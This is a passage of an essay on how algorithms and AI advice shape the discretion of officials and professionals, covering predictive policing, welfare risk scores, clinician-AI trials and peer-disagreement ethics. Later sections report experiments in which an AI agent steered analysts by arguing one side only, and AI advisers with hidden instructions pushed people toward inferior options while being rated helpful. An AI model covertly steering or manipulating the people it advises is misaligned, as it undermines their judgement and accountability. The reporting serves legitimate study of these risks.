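Street-level bureaucrats are public workers, such as police officers and caseworkers, who deal directly with citizens and have discretion over their cases, meaning they can choose among permitted decisions. The political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about them in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1969) and in a 1980 book.

In Lipsky's account, officials have this discretion partly because rules are often vague or contradictory. A law may offer benefits to people who are "available for work" without saying whether that includes a mother whose childcare has just fallen through, so the official has to decide. Officials also have more cases than they can examine properly, so they simplify and develop routines. Lipsky argued that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out" (quoted in Bovens and Zouridis, 2002,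 *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*). For example, if officers on a certain road never stop anyone driving less than 10 km/h over the limit, the limit there is in practice 10 km/h higher.

Frontline officials were therefore taking shortcuts long before they had algorithms. A risk score might replace a worse shortcut, such as relying on the memory of last week's case, or it might become another shortcut.

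### From the street to the software designers

Bovens and Zouridis argued that computers were moving discretion away from frontline officials. In one of their examples, the Dutch student grant system, officials once assessed every student individually and had enormous freedom. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car might conclude that the student needed no grant.

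Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposed decisions. They were still formally responsible, but in practice they pressed a button to agree. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. An official considered a case only if the student objected.

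Bovens and Zouridis call an agency where staff work through templates and computer proposals a "screen-level bureaucracy", and one where software handles routine cases entirely a "system-level bureaucracy". The designers of an automated system still have discretion, because they must turn vague legal terms into code. In the student finance system, they built in a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects every student to whom the rule applies, rather than only the students on one official's list.

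The argument works best for agencies that apply "if this, then that" rules to thousands of similar cases, such as speeding violations. A Dutch patrol officer could once let a driver off with a warning, but by 2002 a camera recorded most violations and a computer sent a fixed fine. Bovens and Zouridis left open whether policing more broadly, teaching or nursing would change in the same way. It is much harder to write a rule for when a social worker should worry about a bruise on a child's arm.

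### Does software curtail discretion or support it?

Other researchers think that computers can strengthen officials' judgement by giving them better information and taking over routine work. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, describe this as a dispute between "curtailment" and "enablement". One of their examples of enablement is SALER, which warns the regional government of Valencia, in Spain, about possible financial irregularities in public contracts. Civil servants treat a warning as a reason to investigate, and they can dismiss it.

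Goldsmith and Yang themselves think that AI moves discretion between levels of an organisation, and that its effect depends heavily on the task and may be good for some purposes and bad for others. In *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles published between 1998 and January 2017 and suggested that digital systems can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. The Dutch grants system fits this quite well. After it was computerised, a girl no longer received less money because she could sew, but students also lost the phone calls that officials had sometimes made to ask how they were getting on.

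An agency's own records may not settle the dispute. Goldsmith and Yang cite a Dutch study of subsidies, by Frans Jorna and Pieter Wagenaar, in which a monitoring system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they used to reach them. Work that looks rule-bound in a database may have involved a good deal of judgement, so interviews and observation matter here despite their small samples.

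### The cage and the colleague

Comparing organisations that use similar software can help show whether the technology determines how much discretion officials keep. Albert Meijer, Lukas Lorenz and Martijn Wessels compared police in Berlin and Amsterdam, who both used systems that predicted where burglaries or other crimes were more likely. Their 2021 study, which Université Laval's *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques* summarises in French, gave the colleague model its name. They interviewed staff at several levels of each force and read policy documents to find out what each system allowed people to do, how the force thought people should use it, and what people believed about it.

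Berlin's KrimPro system divided the city into about 4,500 squares, each 400 metres wide, and estimated the risk of burglary in each one every day. A high-risk rating lasted three days. Staff sent colour-coded maps to local units as PDF files. The local units had not been trained to use the system and did not know how it worked, but they felt strong pressure to follow it. Not everyone agreed that it made the police more effective, since patrolling according to probabilities was very different from their usual work.

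In Amsterdam, the Crime Anticipation System coloured areas yellow, orange or red according to how much the risk was raised. Intelligence specialists used the system and could choose which types of crime to display. They combined its output with their own knowledge in weekly advisory reports and daily briefings for officers on the street. Most of the force never saw the system. Managers insisted that the specialists use it but did not monitor whether they followed its predictions. Most interviewees thought it could help them, although a minority of the specialists saw no added value.

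Meijer and his colleagues called the Berlin arrangement an "algorithmic cage" because the software reinforced managers' existing control. They called the Amsterdam system an "algorithmic colleague" because it supported professional judgement. They traced the difference to what each force considered good policing. Berlin's police regarded a rational organisation backed by algorithms as legitimate, while Amsterdam's thought legitimacy depended on the quality of their professionals' work. Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan (2021), in *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations*, also found that KrimPro conditioned officers' assessments and centralised control, but two of the researchers worked on both studies, so this is not independent confirmation.

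The comparison makes it unlikely that the software alone determined how people used it. But it covers only two forces and relies mostly on interviews. Several things also differed between them, including the recipients' expertise, the pressure to comply and the format of the advice, so we can't tell which mattered most. Nobody measured the quality of the decisions, either. If KrimPro's predictions were good and the local officers' hunches were poor, the cage may have sent patrols to better places than a colleague would have.

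### The people between the algorithm and the patrol

Amsterdam's arrangement depended on specialists who could interpret the map. Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman (2018), in *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, studied the same software in a large Dutch city and found that such specialists can gain a lot of power. Waardenburg spent 410 hours observing the police, including 90 briefings, and the team conducted 18 formal interviews.

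The system used about 50 variables, such as recent crimes in the area and the distance to the home of the nearest known burglar, to predict risk in 125-metre squares for four-hour periods. Its developer, a data scientist who had come from marketing, doubted that officers would try to interpret it. He described them as "very eager to act and not very eager to think". The police therefore had existing staff, the information officers, explain the output. Until then, the information officers had collected data for managers and investigators without having to interpret it, and their work had fairly low status. In their new role they became "intelligence officers".

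The intelligence officers were supposed to support the police on the street, but they increasingly steered them. Waardenburg's dissertation, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), describes them first as messengers for the algorithm, then as its interpreters, and finally as curators. Their recommendations were largely subjective, yet the police officers who received them came to believe more strongly that algorithmic decisions were objective and better than human expertise.

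Suppose the system's map marks a street as high-risk, and an intelligence officer removes it from the briefing because the burglar who worked there is now in prison. That may be a good use of information the system lacks. On another day she adds a street because a known burglar lives nearby, although the system has already taken that into account. Patrol officers hear only where to go, so they can't tell the good adjustment from the bad one, and may not know that anyone has adjusted the system's advice.

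The intelligence officer in this example weighs the advice as she would a colleague's, but the patrol receives a finished instruction that seems to come from a machine. An organisation can therefore follow the colleague model among its intelligence officers while its patrols experience something much closer to the cage. Amsterdam's patrols may have been in a similar position, since most officers there never saw the system either.

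### Social workers who combined a score with their own judgement

Social workers who get a score directly can decide how to use it. Snow asked 13 practitioners about three tools at four sites in the United States and Britain. Nine said they combined the tool's output with their own judgement and were willing to change a decision because of it, which Snow calls "artificing". Five said they ignored the tool, and only one deferred to it. Two people are counted twice because they did different things in different situations.

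Those who combined the two generally understood which data the tool used and what it predicted. They also admitted that people miss things and could see what the tool added. Many had been able to suggest improvements. One practitioner stopped using her tool after her complaints about out-of-date records produced no changes. She had once visited a school about a child whom the tool had flagged as high-risk, only to learn that the child had died. Another practitioner had the same tool and the same problem with its data, but she was involved in a project to make the records more current and kept using the tool.

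Frontline workers seldom had much say in how algorithms were designed, at least in the research literature. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) found only one study that had consulted child welfare workers about their concerns and needs.

Snow also found that people were more comfortable with a tool when it mostly confirmed what they expected. This condition is less reassuring because it resembles selective adherence. Combining a score with judgement didn't guarantee good judgement either. Seven of the nine also showed signs of bias when they discussed invented cases. Several said they would be more cautious about a child the tool rated low-risk because somebody had misjudged a very similar case the week before.

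Snow's finding that deference was rare calls for some caution. Two of the four sites were not yet using their tool in everyday work, so people there had to imagine what they would do. People may also be wrong about their own habits. The one practitioner who deferred had said that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags whom the practitioner had met and found no cause to worry about, she said she would investigate immediately, though she may just have been careful.

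Anna Kawakami and colleagues avoided some of this problem in 2022 by observing and interviewing child welfare workers in Allegheny County who were already using a risk score. How much the workers relied on the score depended on what they knew about a family that wasn't in the model's data, and on what they believed the model could do. They also knew that the score predicted removal from home, while their main concern was whether a child was safe now.

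Pressure from the agency also affected how much workers relied on the score, although officially it was only additional information. A worker may follow a high score because she finds it convincing or because she wants to avoid explaining a different decision to a supervisor, and the records look the same in both cases.

### Clerks who almost never changed the result

Job centre clerks in Poland could also overrule a computer, but hardly ever did. From 2014, job centres had to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk entered a person's answers to 24 questions, and the computer calculated a profile that determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, rated furthest from employment, could get very little help.

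Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz studied the system in 2015 for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Clerks changed the computer's result in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. If the computer had put even 5% of people in the wrong profile, clerks could have corrected at most a fifth of those mistakes.

A clerk who accepted the profile could call the next person in the queue, while a clerk who wanted to change it had to find time to reconsider the case, give a reason, and risk having to defend that reason to a superior. Some clerks also thought the calculation was objective, so they saw little point in changing it. Each clerk may have acted reasonably given the workload, even if the arrangement as a whole provided almost no human check.

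The duty to give reasons can't be the whole explanation. Allegheny's staff also had to give written reasons for overriding the high-risk default, yet they did so far more often than the Polish clerks did. But they could draw on a caller's account and a family's records, while the Polish clerks had a questionnaire whose answers the computer had already used. Deciding which reports to investigate was also the Allegheny staff's main task.

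A low override rate can also hide some disagreement. Polish clerks typed in the answers themselves, so a clerk who thought someone needed help could influence the profile before it appeared. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which child welfare workers "gamed" the information they entered to get around a tool's mistakes. Gaming the inputs gives officials back some discretion, but it leaves no reason on file to review and corrupts the data that a later version of the tool may learn from.

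Poland abandoned the profiles in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal had ruled against part of their legal basis.

### A language model that reads case notes

Language models can process caseworkers' notes, which contain much of the detail that a questionnaire leaves out. Moon and colleagues tested one with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was worried about keeping some families involved with it for too long. Caseworkers there agree a service plan with each family that lists activities, such as a father learning to control his anger. They then write notes about every visit, call and email. The 720 families in the study averaged 73 notes each.

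The researchers used Llama 3.1 to summarise each note and then classify whether it showed work or progress on an activity in the plan. They chose this model because the notes were sensitive and it was small enough to run on their own machines. One researcher also read all 6,031 notes from 100 of the families and labelled them by hand, asking colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

Cohen's kappa measures how well the model and the researcher agreed on which notes were relevant to the plan. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.60 for cases that lasted less than five months, 0.40 for those that lasted about eight to 13 months, and 0.47 for the longest cases. If half the notes were relevant, as was roughly true in the first two groups, the model and the researcher agreed on about 80% of notes in the first group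 and 70% in the second.

The longer cases more often involved courts, children living away from home, and problems nobody had planned for. In one example, the plan is for a parent and child to communicate better, but the parent is then put under house arrest and can't visit. The caseworker may then be doing essential work unrelated to the planned activity. The model was weaker on the longest cases, which the agency particularly wanted to understand and where staff most needed help.

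No caseworker used the model to make a decision, so the study doesn't show how much they would have relied on it. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a more capable model would probably label the notes more accurately. But even correct labels would not fix an outdated plan, and a manager who took "no progress on the plan" to mean "no useful work" would still misjudge the caseworker dealing with the house arrest.

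### Less time with the people concerned

Even before any advice arrives, digital systems can change what officials know about a person. In *The Digital Welfare State* (2026), Kersing studied Rotterdam's welfare services, including a data dashboard in the city's Work and Income Department. Benefit applicants used to meet an official first. Now they start by filling in a digital form, which the official reads. They may still meet the official, but much of their later contact goes to gathering information, filling gaps and correcting errors in the city's data. Kersing concludes that these encounters have often become impersonal and alienating.

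This leaves officials with less of the private information that can justify an override. An official who has spent half an hour with an applicant may have noticed that he can't read the letters the city sends him. An official who has seen only the form has much the same information as the computer, so she may have no good reason to override its advice, even if she is fully allowed to.

More contact with officials doesn't always feel better to the people they deal with, though. Kersing quotes a benefit recipient, Mrs Ceylan, who told a city committee in 2021 that municipal employees came into people's homes in groups of three and searched everything, even the laundry basket. She wanted the city to end both the physical and the digital checks and give her full access to its data about her. Officials' discretion had not protected her from the system, and as she described it, their behaviour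 was a large part of the problem.

### What the organisation decides

A Berlin officer would have had trouble treating the map as a colleague's opinion, because he had no training to help him judge when it might be wrong and was under pressure to comply. A conscientious Polish clerk had the right to change a profile but little time and little extra evidence to go on. In both places, the organisation had largely decided how the advice would be used before any official saw it. *The Organization in the Loop*, which compares German predictive policing with hospitals, likewise argues that organisations enable and restrict what algorithms do.

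Individuals still differ within these limits. Snow met practitioners who had the same tool and the same training but understood the tool very differently, so a manager can't assume that people with the same training will weigh the advice in the same way. She found no apparent link between these differences and years of experience, but with only 13 people she could easily have missed one.

Organisations often respond to such problems by adding a rule, a procedure or a new post. Donatz-Fest found in *Organizing for Responsible Algorithmization* that these measures could both help and hinder responsible use of algorithms at the Netherlands Police. The intelligence officer's post did both, giving the police someone who could question the map but also putting that person's opinions into briefings, where patrols took them for the algorithm's.

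## Do professionals decide better when AI works as a teammate?

Amsterdam's patrol officers received finished instructions and could not question the system that produced them. A doctor or analyst using a language model can ask it for reasons, suggest a competing view, and have it criticise their own view. Some researchers call such a system a teammate. In the main experiments so far, professionals have done better with a full analysis from a language model than without one, but they haven't clearly done better than the AI alone. When a question had no single right answer, they mostly adopted whichever option the AI argued for.

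### People with AI, compared with the better of the two

People working with AI can do better than people alone and still do worse than the AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did substantially better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

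People and AI together can do better or worse than the more accurate of the two alone, as two of the experiments show. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In the other, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In the pooled results, too, combinations did better than the more accurate of the two when that was the people, and worse when it was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

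The clinical data that Campagner and colleagues analysed show the same pattern. But in most of these experiments the advice was a label or a score, and people could not discuss it. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people created something, such as a text, than when they made decisions, though few experiments had tested creative tasks. It was therefore still unclear whether a system that could hold a conversation would do better at decisions too.

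### Two ways to give doctors GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, found no clear improvement when physicians worked with AI. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could look things up as usual, and half could also consult the language model GPT-4. Graders scored how well each physician reasoned towards a diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's median score was 92% when the researchers had it work through the cases alone.

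GPT-4 could have given the physicians much better answers than the ones they gave. Some may never have seen those answers, because they asked it narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case. Others may have seen a good answer and rejected it, as radiologists often do with image classifiers. Goh and colleagues suggested that the cause was the physicians' lack of skill and practice in prompting the model.

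If so, a fixed procedure ought to help. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 70 clinicians, nearly all of them specialists in internal medicine. The researchers wrote instructions for GPT-4 that took every case through the same steps, without retraining the model. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case. The AI then drew up a table showing where the two agreed and disagreed, with brief comments on the evidence for each diagnosis. The clinician could question the AI before giving final answers. The researchers randomly assigned 27 clinicians to read the AI's analysis before writing their own, and 43 to write their own first.

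The trial used the same cases and scoring as the earlier one. Clinicians earned points for the evidence they gave for and against each possible diagnosis, their final diagnosis, and the next steps they proposed. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that they diagnosed 75% of the cases correctly.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians with AI, writing their own analysis first | 82% |
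| Clinicians with AI, reading the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis. Their rise to 82% therefore includes anything they gained just by looking at the case again. They may also have tried less hard the first time if they knew help was coming, but that seems unlikely to explain much, because the physicians without AI in the earlier trial also scored close to 75%.

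The table shows no sign that the clinicians added anything to the AI. The AI alone had the highest of the four averages, at 87%, although its lead over the two assisted groups could be due to chance. The use of written cases may be part of the reason, since they contained everything the AI needed and the clinicians had no patient from whom they could learn more.

### Did the teamwork help, or just the answer?

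GPT-4 alone scored about as well in both trials, so Everett and colleagues credit the clinicians' improvement to the collaborative design, but this compares different groups of physicians at different times. The procedure also guaranteed that every clinician received a complete analysis from the AI. No group received that analysis without the table of agreements and disagreements, so the trial can't show whether the table added anything. Conversation doesn't seem to have been essential, since 14 of the 43 clinicians who went first exchanged nothing with the AI beyond the required steps, and all 14 still changed some of their answers.

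The clinicians who went first improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12 (8%) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score most likely to affect a patient. Eleven of those 12 lost only one point. Everett and colleagues point out that a safety assessment would need to estimate how often such losses harm patients, which written cases can't show.

Clinicians who read the AI's analysis first did 8.9 percentage points better on the same parts of the score than those who read it second. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians on these cases, so anchoring on its answers would usually have helped them. With a weaker AI, anchoring could have lowered their scores.

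The order also changed the AI's analysis, which was often not independent when the clinicians went first. Those clinicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. Everett and colleagues checked a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. The AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the clinician went first, compared with 3% of those where the AI went first.

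Agreement between a doctor and an AI is much less informative if the AI sometimes just repeats the doctor's answer. Suppose the doctor is right about 70% of yes-or-no diagnoses, the AI is right about 80%, and they err independently. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time. If the AI instead repeats the doctor's answer in half of the cases, whatever the evidence, the answers they agree on are right only 78% of the time. The doctor can't tell from the screen whether the AI reached the answer independently or repeated it. In Everett and colleagues' trial, 97% of the clinicians who went first said that seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses.

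### A copilot that listens to the consultation

In a real consultation, doctors have to gather facts before they can analyse them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI assistant in conditions closer to this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, voiced by a language model and based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, the assistant listened and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, along with suggested questions and examinations. It heard only the conversation, so it depended on what the doctor got the patient to say.

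The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. That is about one extra patient in eight, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 23 percentage points. The doctors put the right diagnosis first in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this smaller gain could be due to chance. The assistant may be more useful for reminding doctors of possibilities than for choosing among them. Consultations with it took 10.7% longer, which would add about a minute to a ten-minute appointment.

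The doctors also showed signs of over-reliance. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. To estimate how many of these matches would have happened without the advice, the researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the other consultations, where the doctors couldn't see it. Their first diagnosis still matched its wrong suggestions 38.8% of the time. So roughly two-thirds of the matches would probably have happened anyway. Visible suggestions may have caused the rest, though chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time.

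The comparison somewhat favors the assistant, because the doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up. A search engine might have given them part of the same benefit. The simulated patients and the assistant also both ran on versions of GPT-4o, and a model's description of symptoms may be easier for another model to interpret than a real patient's. The paper lists Medsys AI, the assistant's maker, among its authors' affiliations.

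### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Cases with a known diagnosis leave out a large part of professional work. An analyst has to decide what to measure and which method to use, and these questions often have more than one good answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent can write the code and run the analysis while the expert still makes these decisions.

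Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested the assumption for Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They asked 50 people experienced in causal analysis, which estimates what effect something has had, to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice service. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all members or close it. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an agent that could write and run the analysis. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the choices the analysts had to make to reach a recommendation.

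| Decision | One defensible option | Another defensible option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | By how much each group changed over time | By their levels, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those that had enrolled | The whole membership |
| How to count farms | All equally | In proportion to production |

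Each of these also requires a decision about what the cooperative should aim for. If the advisers persuade farmers to buy more fertiliser, yield per hectare may rise while yield per unit of cost falls. The board had not said which measure should take priority.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The researchers told the agent to make the best honest case for its option, never to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. This means that about 86% picked an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

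KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference on 77% of the decisions before the analyst had taken a position. On 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already chosen a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

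IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article, also reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. A specialist who had studied the same farms for ten years might have had firmer views.

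### Why the recommendation moved less

The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, again chosen by coin flip. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to give the recommendation it favoured, compared with 72 points for the earlier choices. If the agent's preference had no effect, a difference of at least 17 points would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. This estimate is also much less precise than the one for the earlier choices, because each analyst made four of those choices but only one recommendation.

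A smaller effect can be expected because the earlier choices had largely settled the recommendation before the agent argued its case. The board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and according to the Chinese outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points. Suppose one combination of choices gives an estimate of 7% and another gives 1%. An analyst with the first estimate would find it hard to recommend closing the service, and one with the second would find it hard to recommend extending it, whatever the agent argued.

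The data offer some support for this. Using only the options the agent had favoured, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They had not planned this analysis, so the 82% is less reliable than the 86%. They also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started, though a shift of 72 points is too large for that to matter much.

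### What the analysts said afterwards

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

This is weaker evidence than headlines suggested that the experts had not noticed the agent's influence. Someone who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will give reasons for it and may see no need to add who first suggested them. People often adopt a colleague's argument because it is good, and it then becomes their own reason. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. In either case, it is a problem that a manager who read the justifications would have learned almost nothing about how much the agent had shaped the analysis.

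Professionals gave incomplete accounts of such influences long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. Those prices influenced the agents' judgements as much as they influenced students'. The students admitted that the price had affected them, but the agents mostly denied it and cited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

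No group in the trial worked with a human assistant, so it also does not show that an AI is more influential than a person.

### How this differs from automation bias

Both options were defensible, so the analysts who followed the agent did not make a mistake, unlike the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false warning. As Herdağdelen and colleagues point out, this means that nobody can sort the analysts' choices into over-reliance and appropriate reliance. It also means that a reviewer who checks the analysis for errors will find none.

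If two methods are equally good, accepting the agent's choice saves time and does no harm. The AI also seems to have improved the technical work. IT之家 reports that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without. The comparison isn't a fair test, because only 11 people worked without AI and they had chosen to do so, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss.

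Delegation can also make the technical work worse. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while they did a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, but they finished less of the test.

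Even with flawless code, the choice between defensible options can matter a great deal. It decides whose priorities count, as with the cooperative's yields and costs, and the person who signs the analysis is supposed to answer for that. It also affects how much weight agreement between professionals deserves. When the researchers gave the agent no preference, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If 20 organisations each hired an analyst who used that agent, their reports might agree on the method and look like 20 independent judgements, but could contain little more than one. IT之家 says the researchers fear this kind of false consensus.

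### How much a good argument is worth

The agent influenced the analysts without deceiving them. According to the researchers, quoted in KIberblick, it did so by "making the case for only one option". It seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask.

A one-sided argument deserves less weight than its quality suggests, because a skilled writer can often make a convincing case for the worse option too. Suppose an AI agent can write a convincing case for the better of two options nine times in ten, and for the worse one eight times in ten. If an analyst with no initial preference reads a convincing case for one option, the odds that it is the better one are only 9 to 8, or 53%. She would learn more from a weaker writer who could make a good case only for good options. The agent's argument may still contain a fact she didn't know, and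 that fact deserves its full weight.

Outside the laboratory, an agent's preference is rarely random. It may reflect sound practice, in which case it is reasonable to give it some weight, but it may also reflect somebody else's interests. In an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, which Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises, 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions such as buying a fitness tracker. Some of the advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. These advisers shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, yet between 79% and 87% of participants called them helpful. Unlike the analysts' trial, this experiment had a best option, but people still couldn't rely on their impression of the adviser to protect them.

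People can resist persuasion by arguing back, but they seem to do this less with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds, presenting itself to some as a person and to others as an AI. Those who thought they were talking to a person argued more, and coming up with reasons for their own view made them harder to persuade. Those who thought they were talking to an AI mostly listened. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but assume they can't change an AI's. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, the participants argued with it more and its persuasive advantage shrank.

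The people in those experiments were discussing their opinions rather than doing their jobs, so the result may not carry over to a hospital or an analyst's office. If it does, professionals who see the AI as a fixed source of answers may be easier to sway than those who expect to be able to change its position, as they could a colleague's.

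## Does an algorithm's advice deserve the standing of a colleague's?

People who argue with an AI because they think it can change its position are treating it, in that respect, like a colleague. Whether it deserves that treatment depends partly on how often it is right. Philosophers have long debated how far to trust a human adviser who is at least as reliable as oneself. But doctors also expect colleagues to explain their reasoning and answer for their mistakes.

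Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, invent a case useful for comparing the main positions. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. The patient has kidney disease and has had bleeding in the gut. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. The system performs about as well as human clinicians, and the hospital has used it for more than five years. Clots in the lung can kill, but small ones may not need treatment, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding.

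### If the system is as reliable as the doctor

Suppose Dr Parker considers the system as good as she is at judging such cases, and they disagree about one after seeing the same evidence. Before seeing the answers, she had no reason to expect that the system would be the one mistaken if they disagreed. The disagreement alone doesn't give her a reason, so she should become less confident and give both opinions equal weight. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this "equal weight view" by pointing out that if Dr Parker could assume the system had made most of the mistakes whenever they disagreed, she could conclude after 100 disagreements that she was the better judge without checking any outcomes.

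One way to apply the view is to average the clinician's and the system's probabilities, as *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* suggests for its "peer model". If Dr Parker thinks there is a 20% chance that the patient needs blood thinners and the system's figure is 80%, the average is 50%.

Elga admits that the view seems to have unwelcome consequences. Someone whose peers disagree about most difficult questions would apparently have to suspend judgement on nearly all of them, and someone with 99 peers would have to count their own careful thinking as one vote in 100. Dr Parker's problem is more practical. She can suspend judgement, but she can't avoid a decision, because waiting is one of the two options in dispute.

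Pozzi and colleagues discuss a similar case from a 2020 paper by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. Grote and Berens thought deferring to the algorithm would seem reasonable because it had probably learned from the opinions of several experts. But they stressed how hard it is to judge an algorithm without knowing how it reaches its answers.

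The equal weight argument also depends on both parties having the same evidence, and Dr Parker and the system don't. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners. Elga's advice is to ask what the adviser would think with your extra information. In his example, a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that you have been seeding the clouds, and you should adopt the forecast she would make if she knew. With a conversational model, Dr Parker could type in what she has learned and ask again.

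### Why an accurate system may still not be a peer

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, doubt that a doctor and a diagnostic system can have a peer disagreement. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree to order another test. A doctor can't argue with a diagnostic system, but she still needs a justification to dismiss an accurate system's diagnosis, so the whole burden of proof falls on her.

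Their solution is a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor can go ahead if the system confirms her diagnosis but must consult another doctor if it contradicts her. Suppose two doctors and an AI each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and err independently. In 100 cases, the first doctor and the AI will agree 68 times and be right in 64 of those. The second doctor settles the other 32 and gets about 26 right, for a total of about 90 correct answers, compared with 80 for the first doctor alone.

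Four mistakes go unnoticed in this example because the first doctor and the AI agree on them. If their errors overlapped more, so that they were wrong together in 12 cases, those 12 would go unnoticed and the total would fall to about 85. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, call this danger "false confirmation". Jongsma and Sand also objected to treating agreement as needing less justification than disagreement. Pozzi and colleagues point out that in Dr Parker's case, consulting a second doctor would take time that the patient may not have, and that doctor might recommend a third treatment.

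### If the system is more reliable than the doctor

The philosopher Joseph Raz developed a much stronger form of deference for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. They hold that an authority's verdict should pre-empt a person's own reasons, which means replacing them rather than being weighed alongside them. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) sets out the main argument for this view before criticising it. The argument runs roughly as follows.

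1. On a certain kind of question, the authority is wrong less often than I am.
2. I have no other relevant information.
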